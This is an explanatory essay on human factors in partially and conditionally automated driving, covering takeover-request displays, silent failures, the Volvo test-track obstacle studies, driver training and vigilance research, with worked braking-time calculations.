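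The explanations were long. One described a red car changing lanes erratically, suggested that its driver might be ill or drunk, and told the listener to take over before the construction zone. In English, this message is 35 words long and takes 14 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. The participants heard it in German, so the exact time would differ, but anyone who waited for the end of such a message after the beep would have had almost no time left before the construction zone.

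The four versions didn't differ significantly in how much people trusted the car. Wiehr and colleagues didn't report takeover times or the quality of drivers' decisions, so the study shows what people liked but not what helped them drive. It was also small, because the pandemic closed the researchers' university before they reached their planned 48 participants, and each person tried each version only once.

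Wiehr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which drivers responded faster, and kept a longer time to collision, when the car explained early on which manoeuvre would be appropriate. That message gave advice as well as an explanation, so the improvement may not have come from the explanation. A reason is probably most useful when it tells the driver where to look. "Person on the hard shoulder" takes less than two seconds to say and points the driver to the hazard. "Lane markings lost" is just as short, but the driver still has to find the lorry.

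A language model could write a reason for a takeover request in a situation that no engineer had foreseen. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) cites research on using language models to monitor drivers, prevent fatigue by talking to them, negotiate with passengers and make driving decisions. Explaining a takeover request is a different task, in which brevity matters more than fluency. The model would also depend on what the car had detected. If it gave a plausible but wrong reason, a driver with a few seconds to act would have little chance to check it.

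### Marking the hazard or the free lane

A picture can be quicker to take in than a sentence. In the experiment that tested a blue sphere over a slow vehicle, Eriksson and colleagues also tested two displays that showed drivers more of what the car had worked out. They based these on a scheme that divides automation into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A car that requests a takeover can no longer carry out the action safely, but it may still be able to do some or all of the earlier steps.

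A "carpet" showed whether the driver had room to pull out ahead of the cars approaching from behind. It covered the left lane in green if there was room, and otherwise a red barrier appeared along the lane line. An arrow showed the recommended action. It was green and pointed left if the driver could change lanes, or red and pointed backwards if the driver should brake. In every version, the seat also vibrated to request the takeover.

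| Display | Correct when drivers had to wait | Correct when they had room to overtake | Braked although they had room | Median time to change lanes when they had room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration only | 77% | 96% | 12% | 7.0 s |
| Sphere | 79% | 87% | 33% | 6.7 s |
| Carpet | 85% | 100% | 3% | 5.5 s |
| Arrow | 84% | 100% | 7% | 5.5 s |

None of the displays made drivers' first reactions significantly faster. Drivers looked up after about 1.5 seconds and had a hand on the wheel after about 2 seconds. But when there was room, they changed lanes about 1.4 seconds sooner with the carpet or the arrow than with vibration alone. They saved this time between touching the wheel and moving over, when a driver has to check the traffic and decide what to do. At the speeds in the experiment, changing lanes that much sooner would have left the approaching cars about 16 metres further back.

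This is evidence against premise 2, because the car did part of the analysis and drivers used the result. The effect on safety is less certain. When drivers had to wait, the carpet raised the share of correct manoeuvres from 77% to 85%. Each display had about 75 such takeovers, so the difference is about six, and Eriksson and colleagues gave no significance test for it. In about a dozen takeovers with each of these displays, drivers pulled out in front of faster traffic even though the display showed a red barrier or a red arrow to warn them against it.

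The experiment didn't measure trust, although drivers rated the carpet and the arrow as more useful than the sphere. Their head movements suggest that some may have relied on the arrow. About 70 metres after the request, drivers who had to wait turned their heads less with the arrow than with vibration alone. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the arrow reduced the need to check the left lane, or that drivers were looking at the arrow itself. Either would be a problem if the arrow were wrong. The displays were always right, so the experiment can't show how many drivers would have followed bad advice. Mosier and Skitka's review, which the researchers cite, found that even experienced operators sometimes follow a machine's incorrect advice without considering other evidence.

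As with collision warnings in aircraft, a machine that has enough information to give reliable advice could often act on it by itself. The displays are therefore most useful when the car has lost track of only part of the scene. At the road works, it can't detect where the lane goes, but it may still be tracking the lorry and the fast car. It could mark both vehicles, so that the driver would have less to work out but would still need to look at the cones.

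### Asking the driver to look up early

A car can also help by giving the driver more time to look. A monitoring request tells the driver to watch the road because a takeover may follow. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, designed a monitoring request for pedestrian crossings. The car issues it 12 seconds before a crossing and requests a takeover 7 seconds later if it detects people crossing. Drivers who obey the first request therefore have 7 seconds to look around before they must act. In the experiments with animated clips, 7 seconds was long enough to count the nearby cars but not to finish working out where they were.

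The car passes on very little in this design. It only has to detect that it is approaching a place where it may need help, and the driver works out the rest. So a monitoring request doesn't refute premise 2. It is a better reply to premise 4, that the driver must follow the traffic continuously, because the driver has to watch only when the car predicts possible trouble.

Early warnings seem to get people to look. Wiehr and colleagues cite research in which a sound before the handover made people look at the road more and put aside their other task sooner. But drivers who look up don't always act. When Gold and colleagues ran an experiment with a person beside the motorway, some drivers did nothing even after a monitoring request.

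Drivers may also stop obeying monitoring requests. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance* that compliance may be an issue. A driver who has stopped reading for twenty empty crossings might not bother for the next one. But in a town with a crossing every few hundred metres, a driver who always obeyed would spend much of the journey watching the road, as drivers must at Level 2.

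A continuous display of the system's confidence would take the same idea further. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman wanted cars to signal to drivers when the automation was nearing its limits, in a natural way that didn't demand constant attention. He modeled this on parking sensors, which beep faster as the car gets closer to an obstacle. He also warned that too many signals are worse than too few, because they annoy and distract people.

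A car's confidence is harder to measure than its distance to a wall. Suppose a car needs help once in ten hours and alerts the driver whenever its confidence falls below some threshold, which happens for one minute in every hundred. If those six minutes come separately and one coincides with the real problem, the other five are false alarms. These numbers are invented, but any system that rarely needs help will have this difficulty unless its estimates are very good. Lowering the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the car would be more likely to miss the real problem or report it late.

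A dashboard gauge showing the car's confidence is useless to someone watching a film on a phone. If a sound accompanies each drop in confidence, the gauge works much like a monitoring request. The gauge would suit a Level 2 driver better, because that driver is supposed to be watching the road and could use it to decide when to take extra care.

Continuous displays may also affect trust, and more trust isn't always better. Wiehr and colleagues cite a study in which a miniature picture of the car's surroundings increased people's trust, and so did a human-like chauffeur on the screen. The picture contains information about the traffic, but the chauffeur doesn't. The drivers on Volvo's test track who let the car hit an object had trusted it too much. A good confidence display should sometimes lower trust, particularly just before the car gets into difficulty.

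### Vibrations that describe the road

A film occupies the driver's eyes and ears, so Pandey (2021), in *Buzz Buzz*, used an armband that vibrated in five patterns, one each for an accident, a traffic jam, road construction, an animal on the road and a closed road. The analysis covered 134 students who played a phone game while a simulated car drove for 16 minutes. Half wore the armband and had practised the patterns beforehand. The other half had only memorised a list of the five events. The armband vibrated 25 seconds before each event.

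Students with the armband correctly identified an average of 4.3 of the five events, compared with 3.3 for the others. They looked up about 36 times, compared with 134, or roughly once every 26 seconds of driving instead of once every 7. The two groups' game scores were not significantly different, and the students with the armband didn't find the vibrations disruptive.

So people can learn something about the road without looking at it or giving up what they are doing. But they mainly learned the type of event, which the vibration pattern had just signalled. On questions about what would happen next, the two groups differed significantly for only one of the five events. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the groups answered at different times. For those with the armband, the screen went blank 20 seconds before the event, while the others could watch until a second before the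 car responded to it. This probably didn't favour the armband, since the students who wore it had less chance to see the event.

Pandey's simulated car was a Level 4 system and never requested a takeover, so the experiment didn't measure reactions or driving decisions. It didn't measure trust either, although looking up less may be a sign of it. Looking up less would put a Level 3 driver at a disadvantage. A driver who relies on the armband knows that road works are coming but may have no idea what is in the next lane, while one who looks up every 7 seconds has at least seen the lorry and the fast car a few times.

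Vibration patterns are also easy to confuse. Some participants thought the patterns for road construction and for an animal felt similar, and participants gave fewer correct answers about road construction than about the other events. They had learned the patterns less than an hour before, whereas a car owner might have to recognise one months after last feeling it.

### Adapting the request to the driver

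The same message may help one driver but not reach another. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulator studies on how a car might adjust its requests. In the first, 29 people did a task on a tablet until an icon warned them of a hazard 7 seconds ahead. The icon appeared either in their line of sight, as if on the windscreen, or on a second tablet beside the steering wheel.

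Drivers missed 3 requests shown on the windscreen and 15 shown on the tablet. If a missed request counts as a 7-second response, drivers responded about 0.6 seconds faster to the windscreen. They also followed a path closer to the ideal afterwards. The researchers didn't test whether the windscreen display helped drivers choose between manoeuvres, and they measured workload rather than trust.

Gomaa and colleagues then divided the drivers into two groups by where they had looked. The 15 who spent more time looking at their task accounted for 14 of the 18 missed requests, while the other 14 drivers responded equally quickly to both displays. This suggests that a car could watch the driver's eyes and move the warning to the windscreen when the driver is absorbed in something else. It is only a hint, because the two groups overlapped considerably. And if the windscreen is better for absorbed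 drivers and no worse for attentive ones, the car might as well use it for everyone.

In the second study, 37 people were warned 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the car stopped driving itself, with no hazard ahead. The length of the warning did not significantly affect where drivers looked or a brain-activity measure of their mental workload, but it did affect how they rated their own workload. A car would therefore have had little basis for choosing the right warning time from brain activity.

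From these results, Gomaa and colleagues propose longer warnings and windscreen displays for takeovers without a hazard in complex surroundings, and shorter warnings and lower displays for hazards in simple surroundings. The choice of lower displays is surprising, because in their first study, where every takeover involved a hazard, the windscreen display sped up responses most in the simpler surroundings. They also derived these rules by comparing fixed requests, not by testing a car that adapted. Adaptation could have a disadvantage that such comparisons don't reveal, because a driver who gets 12 seconds one day and 5 the next can't learn from experience how long they have.

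### When the message gets in the way

Advice can conflict with a plan the driver has already made. A driver who looks up, sees a gap and starts to steer may then notice a red barrier on the windscreen and have to decide whether the car has detected something they missed. Wiehr and colleagues suspect that people who hear a reason may spend time trying to confirm it. Eriksson and colleagues found that advice made lane changes quicker when there was room, but when drivers had to wait for traffic to pass, they moved over later with the red barrier than with the arrow (medians of 21.4 and 20.8 seconds). The researchers think this may be because the barrier stayed up until the last car had gone by. Half a second is harmless when a driver is waiting behind a tractor, but a display that is slow to update could make a driver miss a gap they had correctly judged to be safe.

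For this reason, a message is probably most useful in the first second or two, before the driver has formed a plan. That is only enough time for a colour, an arrow, or two to three words. Longer explanations have to come earlier, which is possible for mapped road works but not for sudden events. Wiehr and colleagues concede that a car can't realistically predict 30 seconds ahead that someone nearby will run a red light. They suggest that cars could warn each other about erratic drivers, but this would help only drivers who are far enough away to have time to listen.

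A car also can't point out something it hasn't detected. If it misses a motorcycle in the left lane, the carpet will be green, and a driver who trusts the carpet is worse off than one who heard only a chime and checked the mirror.

Showing what the car is about to do can get round part of this problem. If the display draws the car's planned path straight through a stopped lorry, a driver who is looking ahead can see that something is wrong, even though the car hasn't detected the lorry. The same display would help the driver who sees a cyclist wobbling and doesn't know whether the car will slow down. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) covers interfaces of this general kind, designed for silent failures, which are errors that the automation doesn't detect or announce. It cites an experiment that projected a Level 2 car's planned path onto the windscreen. But the driver has to be watching the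 road to see that the path runs through the lorry, so the display can't help someone who is watching a film.

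## Failures that the car does not announce

A Level 2 car can drive towards a stopped lorry without requesting a takeover if its software has missed the lorry or mistaken it for something beside the road. The driver is supposed to watch the road and catch such failures. Many drivers watch less than they should, but even a driver who never looks away has to judge whether the car will brake by itself, which people driving by hand don't have to do.

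When people driving by hand see a stopped lorry in their lane, they brake, but a supervisor also has to predict whether the car is about to brake. That takes some idea of what the car can detect and how late it normally brakes, as well as a picture of the traffic. The duplication argument leaves this prediction out. The automation doesn't have to predict its own actions, so the prediction adds to whatever work the supervisor repeats.

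### Waiting to see whether the car brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h, or 30.56 metres a second, towards a stopped vehicle that the driver can see from a long way off. Stopping from a speed v at a steady deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a. A system that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, therefore has to start 156 metres away:

30.56² / (2 × 3) = 156 m

If the system has missed the vehicle, the driver can brake much harder, at 8 metres per second squared, and stop in 58 metres. But the driver also needs about 1.5 seconds to react, and the car covers another 46 metres in that time:

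30.56² / (2 × 8) + 30.56 × 1.5 = 104 m

Until the car is 156 metres from the vehicle ahead, the driver can't learn anything from the lack of braking, because a working system wouldn't have started braking yet. Once the car is closer than 104 metres, a driver who hasn't begun to react can't stop in time. The car travels between these two points in about 1.7 seconds, so a driver who waits to see whether it brakes has that long to decide that it won't. A driver who decides half a second too late hits the vehicle at 56 km/h, and one who decides a full second too late hits it at 80 km/h.

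As a formula, the time to decide is:

(v / 2) × (1/a_car − 1/a_driver) − reaction time

The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Time to decide |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 s |
| Car normally brakes at 2 m/s² | 4.2 s |
| Car normally brakes at 4 m/s² | 0.4 s |
| Car normally brakes at 5 m/s² | No time |
| Driver takes 2.5 s to react | 0.7 s |
| Driver can brake at only 6 m/s² on a wet road | 1.0 s |
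| Car is travelling at 50 km/h | No time |

Where the table gives no time, the driver would have to start reacting before a working system would have started to brake. The driver has less time to decide at lower speeds, because the moments when gentle and hard braking must begin are closer together while the driver's reaction time stays the same.

In practice the driver has less time than the formula gives. A real system doesn't start braking at the same distance every time, so a driver can't assume it has failed as soon as braking is late. If the normal starting point varies by a second, only 0.7 of the 1.7 seconds remains. The driver also can't rely on looming, the growth of the vehicle's image, because at 104 metres the image of a car 1.8 metres wide is still growing by only about 0.3 degrees a second.

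However, the calculation assumes that the driver can only brake. If the next lane is free, the driver may still be able to steer around the vehicle when it is too late to brake. Automatic emergency braking might also help, unless it has missed the vehicle too.

### Braking before the car would

A driver can avoid the problem by braking without waiting for the car to respond, which works whether or not the system has detected the stopped vehicle. To brake as gently as the car would, the driver has to start reacting about 201 metres from the vehicle, or 6.6 seconds before reaching it.

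The driver has to brake for every stopped vehicle, because nobody can tell in advance which ones the car will miss. Suppose it misses one in a thousand, an invented figure. The driver would then brake for 999 vehicles that the car would have handled. Pressing the brake also usually switches off adaptive cruise control, so the driver would have to switch it back on each time. On an empty motorway this hardly matters, and the car still saves the driver a lot of steering. In traffic that keeps stopping, the driver would do most of the braking, even though they bought the car partly so that it would brake for them.

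A driver who waits repeatedly sees the car brake properly and comes to expect it. With the invented figure, that expectation would be right 99.9% of the time. It's still a bad reason to wait, because braking needlessly is only briefly annoying, while waiting when the car doesn't brake can cause a crash at motorway speed. A driver who always brakes first avoids this problem but never finds out what the car would have done.

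As a less demanding compromise, the driver could hold a foot over the brake during each approach and decide beforehand to press it if the car isn't slowing by, say, the next road sign. If this cut the reaction time from 1.5 seconds to 1 second, the driver would have 2.2 seconds to decide instead of 1.7. But the driver would still have to follow every approach closely and see the stopped vehicle early enough to choose the sign. A van in front can hide the stopped vehicle until the last few seconds.

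### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested what drivers do when the vehicle in front has been hiding an obstacle. In this Volvo test-track study, almost 30% of drivers let the car hit an object. The three experiments involved 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving.

Each participant supervised a Volvo XC90 as it followed another car around the track for half an hour, mostly at 70 km/h. The lead car then swerved around either an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag, leaving the participant about three seconds from the obstacle. At 70 km/h, a car travels 58 metres in three seconds. With the same 1.5-second reaction and hard braking as before, a driver needs 53 metres to stop, so anyone relying on the brakes had about 0.3 seconds to spare. However, the obstacle had been visible earlier,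 on a curve, 14 seconds before the car would reach it. There was no other traffic, so drivers could steer around it as the lead car had.

In one experiment, the car braked by itself two seconds from the obstacle, so nobody could crash. The 30 participants had received only brief instructions to supervise. Only one had started steering before the car braked. Sixteen said afterwards that they had felt no impulse to intervene, most often because they trusted the car.

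In the other two experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle or warn of it. The researchers gave these 76 drivers much more help. Some read a two-page manual explaining that they were responsible for safety and that the car's sensors had limits. Others had half an hour of classroom training, usually a day to two weeks beforehand, with videos of situations the car could not handle. They were also told that the car did not detect objects in the road. All 76 got reminders if they looked away for too long, and half of those with classroom training also got reminders to hold the wheel.

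| Preparation and reminders | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, attention reminders | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Classroom training, attention reminders | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Classroom training, attention and hands-on-wheel reminders | 30 | 9 (30%) |

Altogether, 21 of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle, or 28%. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

According to Victor and colleagues, these drivers crashed because they wrongly expected the car to deal with the obstacle, which they had seen. Of the 16 who crashed after classroom training, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One driver from the group with the manual was about to steer but held back, believing the car would do it. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't.

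Drivers gave those ratings after the event, when those who had hit the rubbish bag had good reason to say they had trusted the car. Looking away may also have mattered more than the explanation allows. The five drivers with the manual who crashed kept their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds, but among those with classroom training, 6 of the 16 who crashed had glanced away in that time, compared with 3 of the 44 who did not crash. Some drivers said they had not noticed the obstacle until the lead car swerved, although their eyes had been pointed at it on the curve. The researchers accept that failing to notice the obstacle could be an alternative explanation.

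The drivers also knew they were in an experiment, with two staff members in the car and soft objects on the road. Two of the five in the manual group said they had decided not to intervene, and some drivers thought hitting the target probably wouldn't be dangerous. They might have acted sooner for a real car with people in it. No group drove manually, so we don't know how many people would have hit a suddenly revealed rubbish bag anyway. With only 76 drivers, the crash rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%.

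Even the low end is a high failure rate for people who had just spent half an hour being reminded to watch the road. The driver who was about to steer had apparently done all the mental work that the duplication argument demands, and still let the car hit the bag. Following the traffic is therefore not always enough at Level 2. But 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle, so people can sometimes catch a silent failure with only a few seconds to act.

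### Hands on the wheel, and a warning

In the group with the manual, none of the five drivers who crashed had touched the wheel in the last 15 seconds, while all 11 who avoided the bag had taken hold of it in the last five. The 11 may have taken hold because they already understood that they had to act, so this difference doesn't show that making drivers hold the wheel would prevent crashes. In the experiment with classroom training, half the drivers were asked to hold the wheel throughout, and slightly more of them crashed than in the other half.

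Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, looked more closely at how drivers respond to such an obstacle. They studied 76 drivers on a test track after 30 minutes of supervised driving. These were apparently the same people as in the two Volvo experiments, so the paper doesn't independently confirm the crash rate. It does trace the order of events, and drivers who crashed were late in every step of their response. Having to hold the wheel didn't make drivers respond earlier. High trust was associated with late responses and low trust with appropriate ones.

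This makes sense if the drivers spent most of the delay deciding. Holding the wheel saves the time it takes to reach for it, which helps only a driver who has already decided to steer. In *The automation effect* (2020), Pipkorn acknowledges that holding the wheel might still help in other kinds of conflict, or with distracted drivers.

The same thesis describes a second experiment, in which the car did request a takeover. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues had 17 people drive towards road works, either by hand or after a period of automation they didn't have to supervise. The automation lasted 4 or 14 minutes, according to a presentation by Pipkorn (2021). The request came shortly before the road works were visible. Everyone took over, nobody hit anything, and they drove about as well as they did after driving by hand.

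Seventeen people are too few to establish that the risk is near zero. If 16% of drivers crashed in such takeovers, a group of that size would still have no crashes about one time in twenty. Cones at the roadside are also easier to deal with than an obstacle that appears from behind another car. But Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza used the swerving lead car and stationary object again in *It’s about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, this time with takeover requests, and nobody crashed. The requests came 9 or 18 seconds before the car would have reached the object, according to Pipkorn's presentation.

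The request gave drivers longer to prepare, and they no longer had to guess whether they or the car would avoid the obstacle. The experiments can't separate these two effects, but extra time is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because drivers in the Volvo experiments could see the obstacle 14 seconds ahead and many of them did not act on it. Even when the request is a plain chime with no information about the hazard, drivers know that they have to act.

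### When the car steers wrongly

A driver can see or feel a car steering wrongly, whereas noticing a failure to brake means noticing that something hasn't happened. But a steering error may leave less time to react. A car doing 30 km/h at an angle of 10 degrees to its lane moves sideways at about 1.4 metres a second. If the nearest wall is two metres to the side, the driver has 1.4 seconds, slightly less than the reaction time in the braking example.

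The error can also be invisible at first. Fortune (2017) described a video of a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, at road works where the lanes had moved. The old lane line was easier to see than the reflective markers that replaced it. The Tesla followed the old line and hit a wall. Fortune gave the misleading markings as the likely cause. If so, the steering would have looked normal until the two routes separated. Even a driver who had noticed the new markers would have had to guess which line the car was following.

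More time doesn't guarantee a response either. Halfway through the drive, the drivers in the manual group had experienced a different failure, in which the car drifted slowly into the next lane. Six of the 16 never steered back, although the car stayed out of its lane for 8 to 18 seconds before correcting itself. The other lane was empty, so they may have seen no danger, or thought the car was changing lanes on purpose. Eight seconds is a long time to respond by the standards of takeover experiments, but these drivers had received no signal that they needed to act.

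Krikorian (2026), in *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, describes a steering failure from the driver's seat. He had used Full Self-Driving for three years without an accident, at first only on highways. Then he tried it on a local road, and it worked well enough to become a habit. On the day of the crash, he was taking his son to a Scout meeting, a drive the family had done hundreds of times. His hands were on the wheel, but he writes that he was monitoring instead of steering. When the wheel jerked during a turn, he took over, and the car hit a wall. He had a concussion, and his children were unhurt.

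Unlike the drivers who hit the rubbish bag, Krikorian did act, so waiting for the car can't fully explain his crash. He may have needed a moment to decide whether the jerk was a mistake or a correction, and then to work out where the wheel should be midway through a turn he hadn't been steering. But he pieced the story together partly from what one of his sons saw, and he doesn't claim to know that the technology caused the crash. A single account also can't show how often such failures happen.

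### Teaching drivers what the car can't do

If drivers crash because they expect too much of the car, teaching them its limits beforehand might help. In the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), subtle differences in consumer information strongly influenced people's understanding of a Level 2 system. It is less clear whether drivers act on that understanding after the car has been driving well for half an hour.

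In the Volvo experiments, the drivers with classroom training had been told that the car would not detect objects in the road, and 16 of the 60 still hit one. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust built up during the drive may override what drivers learned before it. Experiencing a failure did not reliably help either, since 5 of the 16 drivers in the group given a manual hit a bag in the road a quarter of an hour after the car had drifted out of its lane. Comparing the manual and classroom groups is a weak test of training, because the groups were small and every driver whose car did not brake for the obstacle had received some instruction on the car's limits, so training may still have prevented some crashes.

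How the trainer describes a limit might matter. In *Effect of instructing system limitations on the intervening behavior of drivers*, Zhou and colleagues designed an experiment on this for novices who knew nothing about driving automation. They considered whether to tell drivers that the car may fail to issue an alert, and whether to describe its limits by function ("the radar may ignore stationary objects") or by scene ("the car may not brake for the end of a queue"). A driver who knows only the function has to work out, at speed, that it applies to the queue ahead. Describing the scene lets the driver recognise it, much as Klein's fire commanders recognised types of fire, but leaves the driver no better prepared for scenes the trainer left out.

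Drivers also forget a system's limits after learning them. *Enhancing the Driver's Comprehension of ADS's System Limitations* (2023) describes research by Zhou and colleagues on Level 3 driving, in which drivers who had learned the limits took over faster and more successfully at their first takeover request. The benefit shrank after a few requests because drivers easily forgot what they had learned. Those drivers had a request to prompt them, but a Level 2 driver might go months without a silent failure and would then have to remember the limits without a prompt.

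Stephen Casner and Edwin Hutchins, who with Norman wrote the 2016 warning about partial automation, have nevertheless made a detailed case for training. They want every driver of a partially automated car to learn about the automation, themselves, and how the task of driving has changed. Drivers would learn, for example, that mud can disable a radar sensor and that a mattress on the roof can block a camera. Casner and Hutchins also warn about the situation on Volvo's test track, in which the car ahead swerves to avoid a stopped one.

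Casner and Hutchins would teach drivers that people overestimate how well they pay attention and how quickly they can take over, and that their vigilance drops after about 15 to 20 minutes. They would also teach that the car cannot drive itself for any length of time, and that drivers should decide before they get in when to use the automation.

Casner and Hutchins base their optimism on airlines. US regulators mandated a terrain warning system in 1974 and a system that detects other aircraft in 1993. Advanced autopilots arrived in 1983 and were in about half the fleet by 1996. The crash rate had levelled off in the late 1960s. Neither warning system lowered it immediately, and it stayed the same while the autopilots spread. It fell further in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when airlines began training crews to understand automation and its effects on them. Casner and Hutchins say that little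 else changed in the cockpit at that time. The timing suggests that the training helped but doesn't prove it, and the result may not carry over to drivers, because airlines can select their pilots and retrain them regularly. Casner and Hutchins acknowledge studies in which ordinary driver education had little effect on teenagers' later crashes. They argue that automation may be easier to teach, because learners get the point after seeing it do something unexpected once or twice.

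The list of lessons itself shows why no course can cover every scene in which the car will fail. Some of a system's limits are unknown even to the engineers who designed it, and a software update can change how the car behaves. A driver who has memorised last year's failures may trust the car too much in a new scene.

A simpler rule would be for drivers to brake or steer whenever they would have in an ordinary car, whatever they think the automated one will do. It covers unforeseen failures, and drivers already know how to apply it. But a driver who follows it has to judge every situation as if driving by hand, and will often act before the automation does.

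## Whether drivers keep watching

Premise 4 of the duplication argument is that a driver must follow the traffic for as long as the car drives itself. Premise 5 is that people can't keep this up, and that if they could, the automation would save them little. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how long people can keep watching, at first with radar screens and clocks.

### Mackworth's clock

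In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment on the kind of watching that radar operators do. For two hours, a person watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps, one per second. About 24 times an hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the person had to press a key.

In Mackworth's experiment, people missed about one in six of the jumps they were watching for in the first half hour and just over one in four after that. Their accuracy fell early on and then roughly levelled off. Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits* says accuracy "plummeted" after 30 minutes, which is a little strong for these results. It also reports that more recent versions of the experiment have found declines after just 15 minutes.

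Psychologists used to explain the decline mainly by boredom. In a 2008 review, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that watching for rare signals is hard mental work. People rate such tasks as demanding and report more stress afterwards than before. Other researchers still think the mind drifts because the task is dull. This matters for cars because a bored driver might watch better with more to do, such as steering, while a tired one might need a break. If watching is hard work, a driver who supervised properly for two hours might not arrive much fresher than one who drove, which supports the second half of premise 5.

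A road is easier to watch than Mackworth's clock in some ways. The scene keeps changing, a stopped lorry is far more conspicuous than a double jump of the clock's hand, and a driver who misses it may get hurt. But Mackworth's participants had a signal to detect every few minutes. If a car makes one serious mistake in ten hours, its driver gets 1/240 as many signals per hour as they did, and people generally miss more signals when signals are rare. A phone within reach may also distract the driver.

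*Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, by Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, cites earlier research that found attention declined over time in both manual and fully automated driving, as measured by tasks in which people had to detect occasional signals. A decline at Level 2 therefore counts against automation only if it is worse than the decline in manual driving.

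### Why a better system gets less attention

Mica Endsley, who devised the three-level account of situation awareness, wrote in 2017 that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to be aware of what they need to know and able to take over. She called this trade-off the automation conundrum.

One reason is that drivers learn from what happens when they look away. If a car makes a mistake every hour, a driver who reads messages will soon get a fright. If it makes one every 1,000 hours, someone who drives for an hour a day could read messages for nearly three years before anything went wrong.

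The driver also gets less practice. DSHR's Blog describes a hypothetical car that hands over once in 15,000 miles to someone who never drives otherwise. That person would drive perhaps 50 times in their life, each time in a situation the car couldn't handle. People with Level 2 cars still drive plenty themselves, so this is more of a problem for later systems than for today's.

Endsley's trade-off doesn't imply that a more reliable car is more dangerous. If a car makes f serious mistakes an hour and the driver misses a fraction m of them, then:

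missed mistakes per hour = f × m

Suppose a car makes a mistake every 10 hours and its driver misses 5% of them, or one every 200 hours. If an improved car makes a mistake every 1,000 hours and its driver misses half, the driver misses one every 2,000 hours, a tenth as often as before. But if the improved car makes a mistake every 50 hours and its driver also misses half, the driver misses one every 100 hours, twice as often as with the original car. These invented figures show that the outcome depends on how quickly attention falls as reliability rises. Endsley states only that it falls.

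Pilots have more reason than most people to keep their minds from wandering. In *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014), 18 airline pilots flew a descent into New York in a Boeing 747 simulator. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else related to the flight (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated. The pilots chose how much of the descent to automate.

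With the more automated setting, 56% of the pilots' answers were about the wider flight, compared with 29% with the less automated one. Unrelated thoughts were about equally common, at 18% with more automation and 21% with less. So pilots seem to have used the extra automation to think ahead, much as Johannsen and Rouse had suggested, although only 24 of the 144 answers came from the less automated setting.

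Pilots who were on course to meet their altitude and speed targets reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time, compared with 7% for those who were missing them. The mind of a driver alone on an empty motorway probably wanders more, because a descent is one of the busier parts of a flight and the pilots knew they would be asked a question at least every two minutes.

### Drivers who were getting used to the car

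In the autumn of 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project, according to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The employees drove onto the freeway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They had signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and knew that cameras were recording them, but one turned around at 65 mph (105 km/h) to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone.

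Two former Google engineers told the journalist John Markoff, quoted on DSHR's Blog, that employees had climbed into the back seat and out of an open window while the car was moving. The Truth About Cars' *Is Human Involvement a Liability When It Comes to Autonomous Driving?* reports that in 2017 the company, by then called Waymo, released footage of people napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at 56 mph. John Krafcik, who ran Waymo, said it was hard for them to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness".

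Waymo's account doesn't give the number of drivers or how often they stopped paying attention. Waymo was also explaining why it chose to build cars that never need a driver, so it had a reason to pick striking cases. But some drivers clearly stopped watching even though they had promised to watch and were on camera.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has measured how often drivers disengage when using partial automation. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten people a Volvo S90 with a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist. After a month with the system, the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their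 focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). IIHS corrected these figures after finding errors in how researchers had coded the original video.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, analysed the ten drivers again as group A and added 19 others in groups B and C, who drove the same model of car after software updates. The researchers counted drivers as distracted when they were grooming or handling a phone, the car's controls, food or another object. The table shows the percentage of highway driving time that drivers spent distracted.

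| Group | Weeks 1–2, driving manually | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, driving manually | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist | Total hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12% | 6% | 17% | 19% | 2.6 |
| B (10 drivers) | 13% | 7% | 10% | 25% | 3.0 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15% | 32% | 19% | 34% | 25.9 |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were distracted less with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they didn't trust it yet. By the second two weeks, they were distracted more with it than without it, which fits the idea that people stop watching as they get used to a system. Group C was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the beginning.

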